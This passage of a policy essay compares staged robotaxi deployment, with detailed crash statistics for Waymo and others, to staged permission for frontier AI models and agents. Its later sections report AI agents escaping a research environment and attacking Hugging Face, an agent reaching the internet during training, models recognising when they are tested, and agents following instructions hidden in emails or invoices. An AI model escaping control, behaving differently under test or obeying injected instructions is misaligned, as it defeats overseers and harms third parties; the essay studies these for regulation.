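The injury figures differ because Kalra and Paddock counted injured people on all American roads, while Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. Even on the easiest benchmark, a company would need 16 times California's mileage.

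No test program could cover enough miles to compare driverless cars' death rate with that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years without a single death just to show that they were no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% lower death rate, by the usual statistical standards, would take 11 billion miles.

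The same arithmetic applies to rare situations. A car that meets a certain kind of lane closure once every 500,000 miles on average has about a 10% chance of meeting one in 50,000 miles, and it needs 1.5 million miles for a 95% chance. If a company drives only a tenth of its 50,000 test miles on freeways, it has 5,000 miles of freeway evidence. Completing those miles without a problem rules out only problem rates above 600 per million miles.

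A large fleet encounters rare problems much sooner. Waymo had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that rate of between 3 and 4 million miles a week, its cars would encounter the once-in-500,000-miles closure at least six times a week. They cover California's 50,000 miles in under three hours. Many faults appear in full service simply because nearly all the driving happens there.

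### Where the sums break down

The formula treats every mile as a separate trial, but cars that share software and support staff can fail together. For estimating how often mass stoppages happen, the number of days in operation matters more than the number of miles. A year without one shows, with 95% confidence, only that they happen less than about three times a year. Adding cars doesn't lower that upper limit, and it makes the next stoppage worse. Even the year of evidence is doubtful if the fleet was much smaller at the start.

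Shared faults also make counts misleading. Waymo's 13 incursions in the spring of 2026 happened on three days, so treating them as 13 independent events would make us much too confident in the estimated rate.

Software updates cause a different problem, because clean miles directly test only the version that drove them. Suppose a company wants 2 million clean miles on each new version, enough to match the injury rate in Teoh and colleagues' study. Waymo's fleet could drive them in about four days. Fifty test cars driving 100 miles a day each would need 400 days, and the engineers would have changed the software again by then. Most updates leave most of the car's behavior unchanged, so the old miles keep some value, but the mileage total doesn't show how much.

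A contributor to a system-safety mailing list also objected, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock's method considers only a car's mileage, whereas developers take many precautions before they drive at all. The useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had.

For example, suppose a car is either good, with one injury crash per million miles, or dangerous, with 20. A reviewer who has studied the design thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the reviewer should lower that to about 4%. A reviewer who knows nothing about the design might start at 50%, and should still think the chance is 28% after the same test. A short test is therefore much more useful when there is also good evidence about the design. But as the mailing-list contributor also says, strong claims remain hard to prove either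 way.

### What each device can catch

Minimum mileage requirements catch common faults. Over 50,000 miles, a car has a 95% chance of encountering any situation that occurs on average at least once every 17,000 miles or so. That should stop a new developer whose car misjudges ordinary intersections, although a good safety driver may hide the fault by intervening. Waymo had already driven tens of millions of miles when its cars had trouble with school buses, so too little mileage can't have been the main cause. A closed-track test with a parked school bus flashing its lights would have been more useful than another million miles of driving.

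Reviewers can use a safety case to catch a bad design decision before the car has driven anywhere. Uber's engineers chose the one-second pause before braking, and Cruise's engineers chose to have cars pull over after certain collisions. A reviewer who read either rule could have asked what would happen if a person was in the way. Reviewers are less likely to find a perception fault this way, because engineers can't write down a mistake they don't know the software makes. But reviewers can still ask how the company looked for such mistakes, which is more useful than asking for a list of hazards.

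Area limits keep the harm local, but a company learns only about the conditions inside the area. Waymo could not learn from years of driving on city streets how its cars would handle a closed freeway lane. Similarly, the flooded-road recall concerned cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane "on higher speed roadways", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A permit for a new type of road should therefore count as a new stage, even if the company has an excellent record on the old ones. Expanding to the next suburb, with the same kinds of street, needs much less scrutiny.

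Even a small capped fleet can find rare problems within months. If a regulator limits a company to 150 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, the fleet covers 15,000 miles a day and meets a once-in-500,000-miles situation about once a month. In 100 days it has a 95% chance of meeting one at least once. If it had no injury crashes, it could in about four and a half months drive the 2 million miles needed to show that it matches the human injury rate. Three or four months under such a cap therefore produce far more evidence than California's mileage gate, and a shared failure can strand at most 150 cars. But the cap won't reveal an overloaded support team unless the company also shrinks the team in proportion to the fleet.

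The regulator learns from these months only if someone reports what happens. Better incident reports would probably have made a difference in more of the cases in the table than any other measure, because many of the problems first appeared without a crash. Reports from outsiders also matter, since a fire department has no reason to leave out a stop that would embarrass the company.

Even the American crash reports are hard to use. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents that weren't really crashes, didn't happen on a public road or didn't involve the automation, and two that had no usable description. That left 736. After reading each description, they judged that an ordinary person would or might have reported only 22% of these to the police. They could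 calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish few or no mileage figures. They want NHTSA to require companies to report miles by month, location and type of operation, and to mark one complete record for each crash. Both changes would take little work compared with almost anything else regulators ask of these companies.

Partial restrictions don't reveal problems, but they make it easier for a regulator to act on a report. China's permit freeze was partly such a restriction, since the authorities also barred existing robotaxi companies from adding cars until they had analyzed the Wuhan outage, according to Smy. A company that can't add cars can still learn from the ones it has, so freezing growth gives up little as a first response to a fault nobody understands yet, though it isn't enough if the existing cars are dangerous.

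### What delay costs

If driverless cars crash less than people do, every month of delay also leads to injuries that could have been avoided. The best evidence that they do crash less is Waymo's data through June 2026. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer injury crashes. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer in which pedestrians were injured. It counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

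Teoh and colleagues checked the record by a different method, using about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. They found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The sample included only 14 injury crashes, so the uncertainty range for that reduction is 68% to 89%. The agreement between the two groups' results is reassuring because they handled unreported human crashes quite differently. But the check isn't fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage count.

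Some of the advantage also comes from having fewer people to injure, because almost half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. Results for single cities also depend on the method. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates 90% fewer injury crashes, while the rates from Teoh and colleagues work out to 76% fewer. These caveats don't overturn the main finding that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on the surface streets where they operate.

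If a regulator holds back a million Waymo miles a week for a year, and people drive those miles instead, there would be about 60 extra injury crashes using the rates from Teoh and colleagues, or 160 using Waymo's. There would be fewer extra crashes if some of the riders would have taken a train or stayed at home, or if robotaxis add empty miles between trips.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the general case for early deployment in a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*. They modeled many possible futures in which driverless cars were allowed either once they were slightly safer than the average human driver or only once they were nearly perfect. Early deployment usually saved more lives, and could save hundreds of thousands more over several decades, because small safety improvements add up over many miles and because they assumed that the cars would get better with use.

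The last assumption is questionable because cars get better with use only if somebody notices the faults and the repairs work. Waymo's first repairs failed for both school buses and construction zones, though it has a large engineering staff and strong reasons to get them right. A less capable company could put many cars on the road and learn much less from them. This reasoning also requires cars that are already safer than human drivers, which the public can't check for companies that don't publish their miles. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* argues that cities should judge Waymo on its own record because most other companies have driven too few miles to show whether their cars are safer. That is right, so Waymo's record shouldn't help its competitors get permits.

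Early deployment can also cause delay. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that a crash by a car that wasn't quite ready could anger the public enough to stop the industry. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco didn't stop the industry, but each helped end a company's program. Cruise would probably have carried more passengers by now if it had grown more slowly in 2023.

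### Averages and particular failures

Supporters of faster deployment want regulators to judge robotaxis by their overall crash record. GHSA, the association of state highway safety officials, says in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the standard should be "progress, not perfection" and warns against overreacting to a single viral video. NetChoice adds that robotaxi software can be updated after a mistake, whereas no such update follows when a human speeds through a school zone. This is a real advantage of robotaxis.

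In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman objects that the violations happened dozens of times despite at least two attempts to fix them, and that a good overall record doesn't excuse putting children in avoidable danger. He also thinks Waymo overstates its results and that it will take years to learn how safe these cars are at scale. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier quotes a similar objection, that a drug company can't escape the rules for trials of a cancer drug by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both sides compelling.

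The comparison with drug trials is only partly fair, because Waymo now has far more evidence than a company starting a trial. But it does show a difference in who takes the risk. A cancer patient agrees to the trial and may benefit from it, while a road worker behind a row of cones is exposed to the risk of driverless cars without agreeing to it or getting a ride.

The arithmetic also supports the critics. By Waymo's account, nobody was hurt in the November incident on US 101, so it doesn't raise the injury rate. If each of the 13 incursions in the spring had injured a road worker, it would have been a scandal, but Waymo's rate through June would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.72 per million miles, still 81% below the human benchmark.

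Breaking the average down by crash type helps a little. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions, which make up about half of their remaining injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, based on individual crash reports, concludes that Waymo struggles most with stopping safely. A regulator could use that to decide what to test next, but it still wouldn't have learned about the cones from any category of crash.

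Waymo's average is a strong reason to let it keep running on city streets, and a regulator who shut down the whole service over construction zones would probably cause more injuries than they prevented. The average is very weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes them and its driverless cars didn't use them in the years that Teoh and colleagues studied. The R Street Institute wrote in September, in *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), that there was "really no downside" to Waymo's expansion across 18 counties, freeways included, but it was relying on crash data from other kinds of road.

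## What this implies for phased deployment of advanced AI

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have also begun to move them through stages. The companies defined most of the stages themselves and decide when a model is ready for the next one, much as Waymo decided when the public could ride on freeways.

### The stages that companies set for themselves

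OpenAI described its stages on November 18, 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move between stages, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The table follows the fuller account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
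|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers | An isolated environment without live internet | Isolation, monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, for ordinary work | The internet, staff messages, source code, company infrastructure | Training in intended behavior, filters, monitoring |
| Release | Outside people and organizations | A much wider range of tasks and settings | Training in intended behavior, filters, investigation of misuse |

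Before its staff use a model, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security limits and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The company says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

But OpenAI approves its own models. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, and management can reject the recommendations. In September 2026 the company proposed a stronger check for training runs, in which several senior managers would review the safety argument and any one of them could veto the run (凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026)). A veto helps only if some of those managers are willing to miss a launch date. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

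AI models can help design their successors, a risk that driverless cars don't pose, and Anthropic has added a stage to address it. In what it calls an experiment, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between the two waits to commercial pressure.

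Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both figures are very uncertain. Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models would complete the process, so the waits would total 84 days.

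A waiting period does little good if nobody uses it to examine the system, as happened during Waymo's long wait between its last two California approvals. Anthropic made better use of a delay when it put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. It says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so most of its value probably came from the fixes.

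### What the law adds

American state laws mostly require AI companies to publish plans and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, so they are more like NHTSA's crash-reporting order than California's driverless permits.

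The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, although it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. The state's best early warning about driverless cars came from incidents in which they blocked fire engines in San Francisco, and a similar injury test would have excluded those incidents.

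The European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are closer to a test permit. A company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. The authority can suspend the tests, and it writes a report at the end. The company remains liable for any damage. But sandboxes are voluntary, so the company whose system most needs watching may not apply.

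Amodei's proposal goes further than any of these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies, the waiting period and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block a model's release and also a company's internal use of it. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. That would let them experiment as California and Shenzhen did with cars.

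In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings argued that driverless cars and language models both fail in ways that are hard to predict. She also argued that developers must keep maintaining a model as the world around it changes and plan for effects on the wider system, such as a street full of cars that have lost their connection. A similar failure occurred in Wuhan almost three years later.

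### Evidence about particular failures

Regulators should ask for evidence about specific failures as well as a record of long or heavy use. Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses even after driving tens of millions of miles. Similarly, a model could have a billion harmless conversations about recipes, and regulators would still know very little about what it does when it finds an administrator's password.

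Lifland doubts that this kind of review can work yet. He argues that the science of risk assessment is so immature that any decision to block a model will rest on a contested judgment. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to check than an argument about what a model might do, and it also covers failures that nobody has thought of, which a list of tests does not.

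A company can also learn the list of test situations. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which some of its agents had misbehaved, and its new controls caught far more of the bad actions. That is encouraging, but as with Waymo's construction-zone repairs, the examiner also needs situations that the engineers haven't seen.

The lesson still holds despite these objections, as long as regulators don't assume the tests cover every possible failure. A cap limits the damage from unknown failures, and tests can find some of the known ones, so regulators can use both.

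### Data from outside the company

The Cruise case showed how much a regulator can miss when the company holds the video. The closest AI case began in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models that were supposed to stay inside a research environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. OpenAI says it realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

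California sued OpenAI in November and accused it of stonewalling the state's investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). No court has tested these allegations yet. But in the one case everybody agrees about, the victim raised the alarm, as firefighters and a school district did with robotaxis.

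Outside evaluators can supply some independent data. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four groups that OpenAI has taken on. Anthropic has given staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. But the companies still control part of what the evaluators publish. METR said in its November assessment of Anthropic's research that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster.

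That reason may be good. Anyone can film a robotaxi driving between traffic cones, but independent evidence about an AI model often consists of customers' private conversations or research secrets, which makes it harder to obtain. A regulator could read the unredacted reports in confidence. Without needing any access to the AI company, it could also run a hotline for organizations that an AI agent has attacked or disrupted. The hotline would miss subtle harms, such as bad advice that nobody traces back to a model.

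### Restrictions that leave the rest running

AI companies already restrict some abilities while leaving others open, much as the DMV barred driverless Waymos only from freeways. For example, OpenAI reserves some of its models' strongest abilities in cyber defense and the life sciences for vetted users. If a regulator could act only by shutting down a model that hundreds of millions of people use, it would probably wait for a disaster before acting.

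However, a model's skills are much harder to separate than roads. A company can use a map to keep its cars off freeways, but it can't neatly remove a model's ability to break into computers while leaving its ability to fix them, because both depend on understanding how software fails. Filters help, but users rephrase their requests to get around them.

So regulators should aim partial restrictions at access wherever they can. They could, for example, stop an agent from sending money or limit how many copies work together. These restrictions work for agents that run on the company's own computers. They do little about a dangerous answer in a chat, since the user has the information once the answer appears.

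### Rules based on what a system does

AI laws can leave out products that deserve scrutiny, as California's permits leave out Tesla's ride service. The laws often decide what to cover by the amount of computing used in training or the size of the company. But a small model with access to a hospital's records and payment system may do more harm than a much larger one that only answers questions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and EU law, relies on legal computing thresholds, while the company's own *Preparedness Framework* doesn't.

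Researchers have tried to adapt the levels used for cars. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) separates how capable a system is from how much autonomy people give it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operating the agent to observing it. Levels like these describe actual use better than a computing threshold, but they could reproduce the problem with Level 2 cars. A company could say that the user approves every step when in practice the user repeatedly clicks "yes" without reading.

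The best argument for a computing threshold is that a company knows before training whether it will exceed it, whereas nobody knows exactly what a system can do until it exists. Customers may also connect new tools long after release. But regulators can use the computing threshold to decide which companies must test and report, and an agent's permissions to decide how much scrutiny a particular product gets.

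### Many copies failing together

The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan exposed weaknesses that tests of single cars had missed. AI companies run far larger fleets of agents. OpenAI, for example, has put 10,000 to work on a single mathematics problem. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents used an internal service for software packages as a message board, which a test of one agent could not have revealed.

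The time it takes to stop AI agents matters because they can take many actions before they are stopped. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent got limited access to the internet during training. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the job until about two and a half hours later. If 10,000 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 9 million actions in two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The same agents would take 35,000 actions in that time.

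Many AI systems today can stop suddenly without much harm. If a chatbot goes down for an hour, people wait. But a sudden stop becomes dangerous when people depend on the system, as it did in Wuhan. OpenAI's central control also halts frontier research models if the control itself fails. This is sensible for research, but the same rule could leave a public service halfway through thousands of payments.

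A fleet test for AI should therefore include a mass shutdown. The company would halt many agents in the middle of realistic tasks, count what they left unfinished and time how long people take to fix it. It can run this test on copies working in simulated accounts, so that no customers are affected.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

A robotaxi in a locked garage can't hit anyone, so it makes sense to require the first check before it drives on public roads. An AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, as Hugging Face's experience showed. OpenAI itself describes letting staff use a model as a large change in risk. Rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a better guide than driverless car rules, because they apply before anything leaves the building. SB 53 takes a first step by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic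 risks they find in their internal use of models.

A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the model later to correct a mistake. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model, copy it and remove its safeguards. Waymo could repair its recalled cars within two weeks because it controlled all of them. An AI company could offer its model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, but a good record with safeguards on is weak evidence of what people will do after removing them.

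A general model also has no clear operational design domain. The truck in SAE's example, which drives on fixed roads in daylight, is easy to test because its designers can list most of what it will meet. A chatbot may help with a tax return, a love letter and a chemical process within a minute. A regulator can still list the accounts and tools that an agent may use, so staged permission suits agents better than open-ended conversation.

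Some users will deliberately try to make an AI model cause harm, which very few robotaxi passengers do. Attackers search for wording that gets a model to help them, and share it when they find it. The mileage calculations assume that failures happen at a steady rate, but an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it a thousand times in an afternoon. A million conversations without a failure are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a million miles without one.

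Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose and investigators could find it, whereas a model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish test transcripts from real use, though less reliably than people could. Examiners can make tests more realistic and monitor the model afterwards, but a good result will remain weaker evidence than a stopping distance measured on a track.

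The most serious difference is the possible size of the harm. Staged permission depends on learning from harm that society can survive. A Cruise car dragged a woman, who suffered terribly, and the recall that followed protected other people. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, or permanently escaped human control, there might be no chance to fix the next version. Amodei believes that the right choices can make such risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. They disagree about how hard it is to build safe AI, which robotaxi data can't settle. For these risks, regulators would have to act on tests, design evidence and near misses such as the July attack, which OpenAI itself called a "warning shot".

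### A staged permission for an agent

The scheme below is an illustration, with invented numbers, for an agent that reads a user's email, keeps the calendar, shops and pays bills. The agent runs on the company's servers, so the company can limit or stop it.

| Stage | Users | What the agent may do | Gate to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | None | Anything, in simulated accounts with fake money | Outsiders' tests of named failures |
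| Drafting | 1,000 volunteers | Read accounts and prepare actions, which the user carries out | A log of wrong proposals; repairs tested on new cases |
| Small actions | 20,000 | Write to known contacts; spend up to $50 a day on refundable purchases | 60 days of service; a low error rate; a mass-shutdown exercise |
| General service | Cap rises in steps | Write to strangers; pay new recipients; spend up to $500 a day | A fresh review for each new kind of account or action |

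The first gate covers known weaknesses, such as an agent following hidden instructions in an email to forward the user's bank statements. Outside testers would write hundreds of such emails and keep them secret from the company. They would also check whether the agent pays the wrong person, sends private files to a stranger or carries on after the user tells it to stop. The same stages would apply to employees who try the agent on real accounts.

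The third stage combines a purchase count, a set duration and a spending cap. By the same statistics that apply to test miles, 30,000 purchases without an error would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 goes wrong. If each of the 20,000 users let the agent buy one thing a week, the stage would reach 30,000 purchases in 11 days. But people may not notice a wrong payment until their monthly statement arrives, so the stage lasts 60 days. The spending limits mean that if every agent failed at once, they could spend at most $1 million in a day. In general service with a million users, they could spend up to $500 million a day, so the company must first show that it can stop all the agents and clean up afterwards.

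Each month the company would report how many tasks the agent did, how many actions of each type it took, how many of those actions were wrong, and how long it took to stop faulty sessions. It would report serious incidents within 72 hours. Banks, which already handle payment disputes and have no reason to hide the company's mistakes, would separately tell the regulator how many disputed payments were made by an agent.

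If the banks reported a cluster of payments to fraudsters who hid instructions in fake invoices, the regulator could suspend payments to new recipients the same day. Users could still use the calendar and drafts, and pay companies they already use. To regain permission for payments to new recipients, the company would have to handle altered invoices that its engineers had never seen. It would then restart these payments with 20,000 users before offering them to everyone.

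A user's approval isn't enough when an agent's actions could harm other people. When OpenAI's monitor pauses an agent's long session, the user can review the case and decide whether the agent should continue. That is reasonable if the agent might delete the user's own files. But a user can't accept a risk on behalf of a stranger whose server the agent might damage, any more than a robotaxi passenger can accept one on behalf of a road worker. The company should have to approve those actions itself.

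### The case against licensing

Many critics think a permit system would mainly protect the companies that helped write it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). A large company can easily afford safety cases and embedded evaluators, while a startup may spend its first year's money on them. Karpf (2026) shares the suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but he questions whether the industry should police itself at all, pointing out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow down. Waymo's freeway service supports his doubts about self-policing.

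The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more technical argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They wrote that as the cost of training falls, more people will be able to build capable models without seeking permission. They also argued that licensing would leave the world dependent on a few models, so that one weakness could affect an enormous number of products. This is a serious objection for anyone worried about fleet-wide failure, because a regulator could have fewer companies to watch but face much bigger failures when one of them goes wrong.

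Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that governments should regulate how people use AI but not the development of models. He feared that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. His distinction works well for an agent that pays bills, but less well for a model that attacks another company during development, before there is any use to regulate.

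Others would rely on liability, which lets victims sue after they are harmed. Amodei wants to keep liability but says it can't ensure safety on its own, and Mowshowitz agrees. One reason is that an insurer can compensate a victim without anyone learning what went wrong, as under Germany's rules for driverless cars. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

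Delay has drawbacks too. If AI helps find treatments faster, patients will suffer while they wait for an agency to review a safety case. A demanding process can also yield little evidence, as Germany's empty list of passenger permits shows. The California commission's 2026 review of Waymo took 198 days from application to approval, long enough for an AI company to replace the model under review.

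These objections are strongest against a general license to train or publish any model, which would cover thousands of harmless projects and be hard to enforce abroad. They are much weaker against permits for agents that act on accounts at large scale, because those agents can hurt people who never agreed to use them, and the company can still switch them off. A small developer could stay below the user cap and only file reports, so the cost of a full review would fall on companies with enough customers to pay for it.
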